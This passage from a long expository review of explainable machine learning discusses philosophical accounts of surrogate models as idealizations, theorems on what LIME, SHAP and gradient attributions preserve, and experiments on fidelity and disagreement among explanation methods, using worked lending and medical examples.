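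Sullivan also considers whether explaining machine-learning models might require a new kind of idealization. Scientists usually ignore the details of particular cases to reach a general law, while LIME distorts a model's general behaviour to describe a single case. She suggests calling this "hasty generalization" idealization. She adds that researchers can't justify a method just by naming a new practice that it satisfies, and would also need to show why the practice is legitimate.

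### Toy models and the fidelity requirement

Páez agrees with Fleisher that approximation models can provide understanding, but he denies that they are minimalist idealizations. In his later paper he compares very small trees and rule lists, which he calls *toy surrogate models*, to toy models in science. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households on a grid move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. Even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. The model does not closely resemble any actual city, but people still learn from it how segregation could arise without strong prejudice.

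Páez rejects two standard accounts of idealization as descriptions of toy surrogate models. A Galilean idealization is a temporary simplification that scientists hope to remove once they have better mathematics or faster computers. Nobody hopes to remove the simplifications from an approximation tree, because the result would be the opaque model again. A minimalist idealization, which Páez calls Aristotelian, has to contain the true difference-makers and nothing else. He argues that there is only one such set for any given outcome, whereas fitting methods can produce many equally accurate models that use different features. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, and Páez attributes it to the absence of a "known ground truth" that would settle which model is right.

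An approximation can be checked against the opaque model, which is the ground truth. Suppose one tree uses income, another uses address, and both match the lender's model equally well on past applications. Those applications don't show which tree is wrong about the model, but the analyst can test the model on others. If changing only the address never changes a decision, however many applications she tries, she has good evidence that the tree using addresses is wrong.

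Difference-makers also do not always form a single set. The applicant with both a high income and a guarantor would have been approved with either one alone, so her approval has two equally good minimal explanations. If this is a problem for minimalist idealization, it also arises for ordinary causes.

After rejecting both accounts, Páez concludes that a toy surrogate model represents an opaque model partly because of how people use it. For example, a tree is a model of a network partly because someone built it for certain users to employ as a stand-in. He quotes the philosopher Tarja Knuuttila's warning that if representation rests mainly on people's goals, very little follows about how anyone learns from models. In response, he again appeals to success, arguing that a toy surrogate model has value when it helps people use the opaque model and reason correctly about it.

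Páez seems to retreat from his earlier position. In 2019, he required an approximation to be "as faithful to the original model as possible" and completely open about its limitations. In the later paper, he writes that an approximation is not guaranteed to use the same features as the original, and that simplicity can justify some loss of accuracy. He says a toy surrogate model can help people only if it approximates the opaque model's performance "to a reasonable degree" and researchers test it on users.

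The change is smaller than it seems. Páez was already balancing fidelity against comprehensibility in 2019, so "as faithful as possible" never meant as faithful as a tree of unlimited size could be. The new emphasis on successful use also requires fidelity, because a patient who uses a small tree to work out how to lower her diabetes score will succeed only if the tree matches the model on the questions she asks.

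The two conditions no longer include the duty to disclose limitations. They should, because a simpler model leaves out more, so its users need more warning. User tests won't make up for this omission if the researchers check answers against the tree instead of the opaque model.

"Performance" is also ambiguous, because it may refer to how often an approximation matches the opaque model or to how often it is right about the world. Two of Páez's three main examples are impressive only for their accuracy about the world. One is a set of short rule lists for predicting strokes, which Rudin helped to develop. The other is a checklist for deciding which defendants to release before trial, based on 165,000 cases. Using only a defendant's age and previous failures to appear in court, the checklist did about as well as a random forest with 64 features. Both are inherently interpretable models that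 learn from data about real cases, not from the outputs of an opaque model. The checklist's performance is a reason to use it instead of the forest, as Rudin recommends, but it is no evidence that the checklist describes how the forest works. Of the three examples, only the diabetes tree is an approximation model in the sense relevant to Páez's argument.

### Knowing where a model fails

Physicists know much more about the gas law's errors than analysts usually know about those of an approximation tree. They can derive a more accurate equation from statistical mechanics, the theory that explains the behaviour of a gas by the motion of its molecules:

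PV / nRT = 1 + B/v + C/v² + …

Here v is the volume of one mole of the gas, and B and C depend on the temperature and on the forces between molecules. The ideal gas law keeps the 1 and drops everything after it. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, B is about −0.12 litres per mole. At ordinary atmospheric pressure a mole takes up about 24 litres, so the first correction is −0.12/24, or −0.5%. In a volume of one litre, the same correction is −12%. A physicist can therefore work out how wrong the law will be before she takes a measurement, and she knows that the error shrinks as the gas spreads out. As Sullivan points out, she can remove the idealization, see that it made almost no difference, and be justified in using it again.

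No comparable theory exists for most opaque models. An analyst usually can't calculate in advance which applicants a tree will get wrong, and its errors need not grow smoothly as an input changes. The tree and the network may agree after a small change in income, disagree after a slightly larger one, and agree again after one that is larger still. She has to find the failures by testing, and random tests easily miss small groups. If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that the tree gets wrong, a random sample of 300 applicants has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of containing none of them.

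Other differences make this worse. Sullivan observes that the gas law succeeds largely because its users know enough physics to see where the idealizations are. Few loan applicants know enough to see where a tree idealizes the lender's model. Gases also behave the same way from year to year, whereas a lender may retrain its model every few months, and someone must then measure the limits of the old tree again.

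Fleisher considers a related worry, that nobody can be sure an approximation is accurate when nobody understands the model it approximates. He replies that scientists are in roughly the same position with bats, subatomic particles and the climate, which they also know only through imperfect models. He is right that the gas law is an unusually favourable example. No deeper theory gives the exact conditions under which the game between two bats stops being a good guide to evolution. But scientists deal with this uncertainty by treating the model as a hypothesis and testing what follows from it. If approximation models resemble the bat model more than the gas law, their users should do the same.

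They are also better placed to do it, since nobody can rerun the evolution of vampire bats but an analyst can query the lender's model. If a tree implies that guarantors matter only for incomes below 30,000, she can write pairs of applications that differ only in the guarantor, with incomes above and below that threshold, and compare the decisions. She can also invent applicants from rare groups that a random sample would miss, if she thinks of those groups. Analysts can therefore often discover an approximation's limits by testing, even though nobody can derive them. An applicant who receives only the tree depends on someone else to run these tests and tell her the results.

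Scientists who use opaque models to look for new ideas can tolerate more error. Suppose a network predicts which patients will respond to a drug, and an approximation tree suggests that the level of a certain protein matters. Páez says that such correlations can be a first step towards causal knowledge because researchers can investigate them further. A biologist can alter the protein level in the laboratory and see what happens. If the effect is real, it doesn't matter whether the tree was right about the network, because her evidence now comes from the experiment. If the tree was wrong, she has probably lost some months of work. By contrast, a refused applicant might spend those months looking for a better-paid job when she only needed a guarantor, and may never find out that the explanation was wrong.

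## Mathematical results on what an approximation preserves

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several general results about approximation models, although an analyst usually can't calculate where a particular tree will go wrong. Each proof assumes something about the opaque model *f*, the family of simple models that contains its approximation *g*, or the inputs used to compare them. Two functions small enough to work out by hand illustrate most of the difficulties.

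### Two small functions

Suppose *f* takes two inputs, each of them −1 or 1, and multiplies them:

f = x₁ · x₂

The output is 1 if the inputs agree and −1 if they differ. An analyst fits a linear model g = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ by least squares, treating the four possible cases as equally likely. Each input then averages zero and is independent of the other, so each coefficient is simply the average of *f* times that input:

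b₁ = average of x₁ · (x₁x₂) = average of x₂ = 0

The second step works because x₁² is always 1. By the same reasoning b₂ is zero, and so is b₀, the average of *f*. The best linear model therefore always outputs 0. A reader would conclude that neither input matters, although changing either one always reverses the output of *f*.

A decision tree of depth two reproduces *f* exactly by testing whether x₁ is 1 and then whether x₂ is 1. So the failure comes from using linear models, not from approximation in general. But the usual fitting algorithm might not find this tree. Splitting on either input first leaves as many 1s as −1s in both groups, so the Gini impurity stays at 0.5 and neither split appears to help. Exact trees can also be enormous. If *f* is the product of 20 such inputs, every branch has to test all 20, because changing any one of them reverses the answer. The tree then needs 2²⁰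 leaves, slightly over a million.

A linear model does better if the analyst cares only about cases near one point, such as (1, 1). LIME's weighting formula gives a case with one input changed much less weight than (1, 1) itself, and the case with both changed less still. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the best linear fit under these weights approaches g = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | *f* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
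| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

This model is right about changing either input and badly wrong about changing both.

The other function has one input, x, which can be any number:

f = x³ − x

The analyst wants to know how x affects the output near x = 0. She fits a line by least squares over the interval from −h to h, with all values equally likely. Its slope is the average of x · f divided by the average of x²:

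slope = (h⁴/5 − h²/3) ÷ (h²/3) = −1 + 0.6h²

| h | Slope | Share of the variation in *f* that the line accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.994 | over 99.99% |
| 1.29 | about 0 | about 0% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 64% |

The direction of influence reverses as the neighbourhood grows, as Poyiadzi and his co-authors saw in their neural network. Each direction is correct for some changes in x. Raising x from 0 to 0.5 lowers *f* to −0.375, but raising it to 2 increases *f* to 6. Readers therefore need to know how wide an interval the analyst used and how large a change they have in mind.

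### What LIME's weights converge to

LIME samples at random, so its weights vary from run to run. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derive the values that the weights approach as the number of samples grows. They study the version of LIME for tables of numbers, which divides the range of each feature into boxes, by default four that each hold a quarter of the data. For a feature such as income, the linear model *g* takes as input only whether a sampled income falls in the same box as the applicant's.

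Their theorem makes LIME's task as easy as possible. It assumes that *f* is itself linear, that the samples follow a bell curve, and that LIME has no penalty for complexity. If *f* multiplies feature j by aⱼ, their formula for LIME's weight can be rearranged as follows:

weight of feature j → aⱼ × (average of xⱼ inside the box − average of xⱼ outside it)

Both averages count samples near the applicant more heavily. If *f* ignores a feature, aⱼ is zero and so is the feature's weight, apart from random error that halves each time the analyst quadruples the number of samples. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this with ten features and the function f = 10x₁ − 10x₂. LIME gave weights of about 11.4 and −4.1 to the first two features and nearly zero to the rest. LIME identified the right features, but the first weight was almost three times the size of the second, even though *f* is equally sensitive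 to both features.

The weights also depend on the width of the neighbourhood. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. A simpler case makes the reason easier to see. Let f = 10x, where x is income on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and take an applicant at 0.5. Her box runs from 0 to about 0.67. By the formula, LIME's weight for income would be:

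| Width of neighbourhood | Weight of income |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.1 |
| 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.3 |

The function is the same in each row and always rises with income. In the wide neighbourhood, most of the weighted samples outside her box lie below it, so being in the box looks like an advantage. In the narrow one, most lie above it, so being in the box looks like a disadvantage. The weight measures the difference between being in the box and being outside it, so a reader who takes it as the effect of earning more will sometimes get the direction wrong.

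More sampling doesn't remove this problem or make *g* accurate for the applicant herself. At a width of 1, *g* outputs about 3.3 for her, because it can only output an average for her box, whereas *f* outputs 5. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that some error of this kind generally remains.

These results apply only to linear approximations fitted the way LIME fits them. The exact widths at which features vanish don't apply to the standard software, which measures distance using boxes rather than the original values. But if a method can lose an important feature of a linear function, there is little reason to expect it to do better when *f* is complicated. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, a 2020 paper, derives similar limits for the version of LIME that deletes words, and finds that the explanations make sense when *f* is linear or a simple decision tree.

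### No best explanation for every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight popular explanation methods all fit a linear model to *f* around one input. They differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the mismatch. LIME and KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate SHAP values, both switch features on and off and minimise squared error, but they weight the combinations differently. SmoothGrad adds small random amounts to the features and averages the *gradient*, the list of rates at which *f* changes with each feature. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the input being explained.

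So SHAP values also come from an approximation model, although their developers derived them from game theory. Similarly, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that when *f* is smooth, LIME's weight for a patch of a photograph resembles the sum of the integrated gradients in that patch. When two methods disagree about a decision, each may therefore be correct about its own neighbourhood.

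Han and her co-authors also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the chosen family can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation from that family fits *f* in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least *d* in another. This is because, by the definition of *d*, every model in the family has an error of at least *d* at some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

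For f = x³ − x between −2 and 2, even the best line, 2x, is wrong by 2 at some points. The line with slope −0.994, which fits very well near zero, is wrong by almost 8 at x = 2.

Unlike the analysis of LIME's weights, this theorem applies to every kind of approximation model. A tree gives one output per leaf, and here *f* ranges from −6 to 6, so a tree with four leaves must be wrong by at least 1.5 somewhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee any error if the family contains *f* itself, as the trees of depth two contain x₁ · x₂, because *d* is then zero. It also doesn't identify the bad neighbourhood or show whether any real applicant falls in it. The analyst can still use approximations, but she has good reason to state the neighbourhood with every explanation.

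To choose among methods, Han and colleagues propose checking whether a method recovers *f* when *f* is as simple as *g*. With a linear *f* and continuous features, plain gradients and SmoothGrad pass. LIME and KernelSHAP don't, because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so a weight of 2 on a feature whose value is 3 comes out as 6. Because LIME and KernelSHAP switch features fully on and off, they can also miss an effect completely. If f = sin(πx) and the case has x = 1, comparing x = 1 with x = 0 gives an output of zero both times, although *f* rises to 1 in between. They are much better suited to yes-or-no features.

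The choice of neighbourhood also affects comparisons between methods. Han and her co-authors explained a neural network that predicted life expectancy, then altered the features that each method rated least important and measured how little the output changed. LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best when the researchers replaced features with zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients were best when the researchers added small random amounts. Methods did better when the test altered inputs the same way they do.

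### When attributions do no better than guessing

An applicant who sees a positive score beside "income" will probably assume that earning more would help her. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that she often has no right to assume this. Their theorem covers any method of scoring features that has two properties:

- *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between *f*'s output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases, the baseline.
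- *Linearity* means that if *f* just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. (The second property concerns the scoring method, and *f* itself can be as curved as one likes.)

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score:

score = f(x) − average of *f* over the baseline

This formula doesn't include the slope of *f*. Suppose two lending models use only income, and both output 0.5 for an applicant and an average of 0.4 over the baseline. Her income then scores 0.1 under both. But near her income, one model's output can rise with income while the other's falls, because their outputs at incomes far from hers can keep both averages at 0.4. The general proof uses the same idea. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, one can construct a model that behaves that way nearby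 and whose outputs elsewhere produce that score.

The theorem treats the applicant's question as a statistical test. Someone sees only the score and has to decide whether *f* rises or falls with income. *Specificity* is her chance of being right about a rising model, and *sensitivity* is her chance of being right about a falling one, each for the model on which she does worst. Bilodeau and his co-authors prove that

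specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

She could reach 1 by ignoring the score and tossing a coin, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The proof requires that some of the baseline lie outside the applicant's neighbourhood and that the family of possible models be flexible enough to vary freely there. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition. But the theorem concerns the worst models in the family, and the networks people actually train might be better behaved. To test this, Bilodeau and his co-authors trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They checked whether the scores could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets but were also close to chance on images.

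The scores can have the wrong sign even for very simple functions. For example, f(x) = x² − x increases with x at x = 1. If half the baseline has x = 0.8 and the other half has x = −0.8, the average output over the baseline is 0.64. Since f(1) = 0, x scores −0.64. For functions of the form axⁿ − x with a random *a*, Bilodeau and his co-authors prove that, under certain conditions on the baseline, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

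SHAP scores still correctly divide up the difference between this case and the average, but that is a separate matter from what would happen if the applicant earned more. The theorem doesn't apply to decision trees, LIME or plain gradients. Bilodeau and his co-authors prove that the gradient reliably answers questions about small enough changes.

Even a correct division of a prediction among features can be hard to use when the features interact. For f = x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), SHAP gives each input a score of ½, although neither has any average effect on its own. A single score of 1 for the pair would be clearer. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) develops this approach and proves that linear scores for single features fail for some extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups avoid the problem.

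Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that people decide exactly what they want to know and then query *f* directly. They calculate how many queries it takes to detect that *f* responds to a feature, provided that *f* can't change too abruptly. If L is the fastest that *f* can change, δ the range of the feature that matters and ε the smallest effect worth detecting, the chance of detecting it with n random queries is

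1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five queries give a 92% chance. For ten features together, the number of queries needed rises to roughly 20,000. This supports the earlier objection to Páez that an applicant with one question doesn't need an approximation model. It also means that the number of queries grows quickly for someone who wants the sort of understanding he has in mind, of how a model's many features act together.

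### How much one explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, measure how far an explanation narrows down what *f* could be. They start with all the functions in some family that give the same output as *f* for the applicant, then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the remaining set is less complex than the original, meaning its functions are less able to fit random noise, so ruling out a few functions is not enough by itself.

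By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if *f* could be any smooth function, and SHAP scores are uninformative if *f* could be a decision tree of any depth. These explanations become informative if the recipient also knows that *f* is simple or changes slowly. For example, the lender's model gave an applicant a score of 0.40 and would have given her 0.50, enough for approval, with 4,000 more in income. She can't work out from this alone whether 3,000 more would have been enough. If the lender adds that the score never changes by more than 0.03 for each 1,000 of income, she can work out that 3,000 more would have given her between 0.47 and 0.49, which is not enough.

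Günther and his co-authors call current local explanations "meaningless" without such assurances, and doubt that they could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. This judgment is too harsh on counterfactuals. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with 4,000 more in income may not need to know anything else about *f*. The result is a much bigger problem for anyone who generalizes from one explanation to other cases.

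The result covers explanations of single decisions, so it isn't evidence against a global tree. As another remedy, Günther and colleagues propose certifying that an explanation holds throughout a region, not just at one point. Páez similarly required approximation models to come with information about their limits.

### High fidelity does not fix the reasons

Suppose *f* adds an applicant's income and savings, both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

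f = x₁ + x₂

If income (x₁) and savings (x₂) have correlation ρ, the best approximations that use only one feature are (1 + ρ)x₁ and (1 + ρ)x₂, and each accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation in *f*. With a correlation of 0.9, that share is 95%. One analyst could report that the model bases its output on income and another that it bases its output on savings, with identical fidelity, even though *f* uses both equally.

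This problem affects all approximation models. If two features always coincide in the tested cases, one can replace the other in any tree, rule list or formula without changing any output for those cases.

The analyst can separate the two explanations by running *f* on invented applicants whose income and savings vary independently. The income rule and the savings rule then each account for less than 10% of the variation in *f*, which is good evidence that *f* uses both features. But many of these applicants are unusual, such as high earners with no savings. A real model will have been trained on few people like them, so the test may reveal erratic behaviour that no real applicant will encounter. With realistic inputs, such as those that Bastani and his co-authors generated, the analyst can measure fidelity on the kinds of applicants the model will encounter, but can't separate the effects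 of correlated features. An analyst who wants to identify the reasons for a model's outputs therefore needs both kinds of input.

Two trees can agree on every possible input while their paths suggest different reasons for the same decision. For example, two trees can both implement the rule "approve if income is high or there is a guarantor". One tests income first and approves a high earner immediately. The other tests for a guarantor first, so its path for a high earner without one is "no guarantor, high income: approve". A careless reader might think that the lack of a guarantor contributed to the approval.

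*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) removes this ambiguity by rewriting a tree as a list of alternative conditions, each sufficient for the decision. The list gives the same predictions as the tree, and none of its conditions includes a redundant feature. In this example, both trees become "high income, or a guarantor".

This second kind of disagreement is much less serious. If two models produce the same output for every input, any change to the input affects both outputs in the same way, even if the models work differently inside.

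### Guaranteed equivalence and its cost

For some opaque models, it is possible to prove that an approximation always agrees with the original. The main examples are random forests and other *ensembles* of decision trees. The questions in the trees divide the possible inputs into boxes, and the ensemble gives the same answer for every input in a box. Vidal and Schiffer used this fact in 2020 to build "born-again trees". Their algorithm works through the boxes to find the smallest single tree that agrees with the ensemble on every input.

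The difficulty is the number of boxes, which reaches 10¹⁰ (ten billion) with ten features and nine thresholds on each. Vidal and Ferry explain that comparing two ordinary trees is quick, but even checking whether one tree agrees with an ensemble everywhere is NP-hard. No known method for such problems avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst cases. The algorithm also needs access to the trees inside the ensemble, so outsiders who can only submit applications can't use it.

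The result may not be readable either. *PACE* (2026) points out that a tree guaranteed to match the ensemble may remain very large, while a small tree fitted to sampled inputs is not guaranteed to match it exactly.

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study when shallow trees of simple questions can approximate a yes-or-no classification. They show that if there is even a weak general limit on how deep the trees must become as the required accuracy rises, then some fixed depth is enough for every level of accuracy and every distribution of inputs. A tree of that depth can still be too large for a person to follow. For example, the product of 20 inputs never needs a tree deeper than 20, but that tree has about a million leaves.

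Recent work has therefore pursued weaker goals. In 2025, Emine and colleagues looked for a smaller ensemble, rather than a single tree, that makes exactly the same predictions as the original. According to Vidal and Ferry, the method discards some trees and reweights the others, then searches for an input on which the old and new ensembles disagree. If it finds one, it adds that input as a constraint and tries again, stopping only when no such input exists. The resulting ensemble is smaller and faster, but people may still be unable to follow it.

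*PINE* (2026) also weakens the guarantee, requiring agreement only in a region that resembles the real data, which allows smaller ensembles. Akkerman and colleagues weakened it further in 2026 by requiring agreement only where the data are realistic and the original ensemble is confident. Their method can also add new trees that each replace several old ones. But their guarantee excludes cases where the original ensemble is unsure, and for a lender these are often the cases that applicants contest.

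Restricting the guarantee to realistic inputs also brings back the problem of correlated features. If high income and a good address almost always go together, people who have only one of them may fall outside the guaranteed region. A model that decides by address could then pass as equivalent to one that decides by income, because the two provably agree on everyone inside the region.

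## Computational experiments on fidelity and disagreement

Analysts can rarely prove that an approximation matches an opaque model, so they usually measure the match on test cases. The results vary with the task, the size of the approximation, and what the analyst counts as a match.

### Trees extracted from networks and forests

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on records of 303 heart patients, 468 examples of DNA that might contain promoters, 20,000 examples of DNA that might code for proteins, and the votes of 435 members of Congress. The neural networks it approximated were small by today's standards, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units.

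| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Network's mistakes that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

Craven and Shavlik do not give the last column, but it follows from the others if each task has only two possible answers. On the promoters, the network and the tree disagree in 14.3% of cases. The network is more accurate by 3 percentage points, so it must be right and the tree wrong in 8.65% of cases, and the tree right and the network wrong in 5.65%. The network is wrong in 9.4% of cases, so the tree makes the same mistake in 3.75% of cases, or 40% of the network's mistakes.

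An approximation should describe the network, including its faults, and by this standard the promoter tree is poor. An engineer who used it to find the network's errors would miss most of them. The heart-disease tree repeats nine in ten of its network's mistakes. The two trees look much closer in quality when judged by their fidelity scores, because any two models that are usually right will usually agree.

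The trees averaged between 9 and 12 questions, within the limit of 15. But a single question in a Trepan tree can combine several conditions, such as whether at least two of three hold, so the ten questions in the average protein tree contained 36 conditions. This is still compact compared with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned its trees directly from the data. C4.5 used 155 questions for the same task and was slightly less accurate.

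Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity on most classification tasks with the F1 score, which is harder to inflate when one answer is rare:

F1 = 2 × (cases both models call high-risk) ÷ (cases *f* calls high-risk + cases *g* calls high-risk)

Suppose *f* labels 12 of 100 patients high-risk and *g* labels 10 high-risk, 9 of them the same people. The models agree on 96 patients, but F1 is 18/22, or 0.82. A tree that labeled everyone low-risk would still agree with *f* on 88 patients, but its F1 would be zero.

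On breast cancer, the extracted trees scored 0.957 against a random forest and 0.956 against a neural network. On prostate cancer, with data on only 97 patients, the scores were 0.900 and 0.842. The method that generates extra inputs did better than CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm, in all twelve comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. It also did better at every tree size the researchers tried on the diabetes forest.

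Fidelity depends on the opaque model as well as on the method. Bastani and his co-authors trained a forest and a network to predict the grades of the same 382 students, then extracted a tree from each. The root-mean-square difference between a tree's predictions and those of its original model was about 0.6 grade points for the forest and 2.1 for the network. The network's own root-mean-square error in predicting grades was 2.6, only slightly larger than the tree's error in reproducing the network.

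The diabetes forest was a poor predictor, with an F1 score of only 0.24 against patients' real outcomes. The tree extracted from it revealed a fault that a simpler summary missed. The tree classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they also had one of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes, but suggested that such patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who might have advised them on reducing their risk. If so, relying on the forest's predictions would mean withholding preventive care from people who needed it.

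A standard ranking of the forest's features by influence didn't reveal the pattern, because none of these diagnoses was in the top 40. The effect exists only among older patients with high cholesterol. This supports Páez's claim that a global approximation can help people see how features work together. The tree only suggested the pattern, though, and the researchers established it by checking for it in both the forest and the data.

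### Rule sets and the figure of 85%

In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) used if-then rules instead of a tree. Their method, MUSE, divides people into groups, such as smokers who don't exercise, then gives separate rules describing how the opaque model treats each group. They tested it on records of 86,000 defendants, 21,000 school students and 33,000 users of an online health portal. Their detailed results are for a five-layer neural network that predicted which of the portal's users had depression.

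With an average of ten conditions per rule, MUSE matched the network's predictions for about 80% of people. The other methods in the comparison needed at least 20 conditions per rule to do as well. Ten conditions are already a lot to keep in mind, and MUSE's predictions still differ from the network's for about one person in five.

Sullivan cites this paper for the figure of about 85% agreement that she uses against feature-importance methods, but it supports a narrower claim, because MUSE produces rules rather than importance scores and the comparison didn't include SHAP. In the text, 85% appears only in the appendix, as a threshold for tuning the method. Sullivan may have read a higher figure off a graph, or taken it from an earlier version of the work by the same four researchers. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), that earlier version, reports about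 85% agreement for rules with ten conditions on what seems to be the same task.

LIME also reached about 85% in the earlier version, but it needed around 20 local models, while the rules needed only five groups. The figure therefore describes a trade-off between size and fidelity on one data set, not an upper limit on any method. It is also weak evidence about how well a LIME explanation fits the single decision it is meant to explain, because the researchers combined local models to cover everybody. Sullivan's doubt about whether 80% agreement is enough doesn't depend on the figure, and the 2019 results give her a better example than the one she used.

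### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same decision and compared the results, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal for which two explanations disagreed on whether an earlier bankruptcy counted towards refusal or against it.

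Nearly all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the numerical scores, because the methods calculate them differently. They looked at which features came top, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Suppose two methods explain the same refusal as follows:

| Place | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income, against approval | Income, against approval |
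| 2 | Debts, against approval | District, against approval |
| 3 | District, for approval | Savings, against approval |

Two of the three features are in both lists, so *feature agreement* is 2/3. Only income has the same rank in both, so *rank agreement* is 1/3. *Sign agreement* is also 1/3, because the methods assign opposite signs to district.

The researchers compared six explanation methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients) in all 15 possible pairs. One of their opaque models was a neural network trained on seven features of 4,937 defendants to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial risk score, would rate them high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the two methods' rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other.

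Feature agreement was higher, but it is a very easy test on this task. The researchers compared the top five features out of seven, and any two such lists share at least three, so the score can't fall below 0.6. Random lists would average 0.71.

Disagreement was worse on data with more features. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, the researchers compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random rankings of a 44-word sentence would score about 0.02, so the methods agreed more than chance would predict, but each would usually rank a different word first.

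On photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored patches of an image or individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP score patches, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad score pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods disagree more as models become more complex and harder to approximate. They found at least as much disagreement about neural networks as about logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Complexity can't be the whole cause, since the methods also disagreed about logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but the two pairs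 did not agree with each other. The first pair measures how fast the output would change, while the second measures something closer to how much each feature contributed. Han and her co-authors later proved that methods can also disagree because they describe different neighbourhoods of the input.

Two explanations can disagree without either being false, but the analyst still has to decide what to do about the disagreement. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. The participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of responses. That percentage is weak evidence of how common disagreement is, because Krishna and colleagues had picked the pairs to cover various levels of it. More worryingly, in 86% of responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing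 their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Bilodeau and his co-authors advise analysts to decide what they want to know and then query the model. Doing so would often settle the matter. In the bankruptcy case, an analyst can delete the bankruptcy and see whether the model still refuses the loan.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the opaque model so that explanation methods agree more about it. This may reduce confusion, but agreement produced by training is poor evidence that the explanations are correct, much as matching testimony is less convincing when the witnesses have rehearsed together.

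### Repeated runs and small changes to the input

The same method can also extract different trees from the same model. When Bastani and his co-authors repeated their extractions from the diabetes forest with only 2,000 samples for each question, two trees had the same question at 52% of corresponding points, compared with 67% for 20,000 samples. The measure is strict, because it counts "over 50" and "over 51" as different questions, so it may understate how alike the trees are. Even so, an analyst who extracts one tree and presents each of its questions as a fact about the forest claims too much.

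More stable explanations aren't always more faithful. *φ-Table* (2025) fits a simple formula to an opaque model's output, using only the features that SHAP ranks as most important. It then refits the formula to 50 random resamplings of the same cases to measure how much the coefficients change, and repeats the whole procedure for 20 divisions of the data. The formulas were both faithful and stable on data about air quality and power plants. On data about concrete strength and aircraft wing noise, they were stable but only moderately faithful. On Californian house prices, fidelity was also moderate, but the coefficients were the least stable of all.

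The concrete result is like fitting a line to x³ − x between −2 and 2. An analyst with plenty of data will get nearly the same upward slope every time, and that slope will have the wrong sign for small changes near zero. Stability shows that the result doesn't depend on the particular sample, but not that a line was a suitable approximation.

Sullivan cites a 2019 study by Ghorbani and colleagues, which found that feature-importance methods are highly sensitive to small changes in the input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) therefore distinguishes between fidelity, stability under repeated sampling, and *regularity*, which is high when similar inputs receive similar explanations.

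High regularity is desirable only where the opaque model itself changes smoothly, though. If the lender's model treats applicants with incomes of 29,900 and 30,100 very differently, their explanations should differ as well, and a smooth account would hide the threshold. An analyst therefore has to check the model before treating an irregular explanation as faulty.

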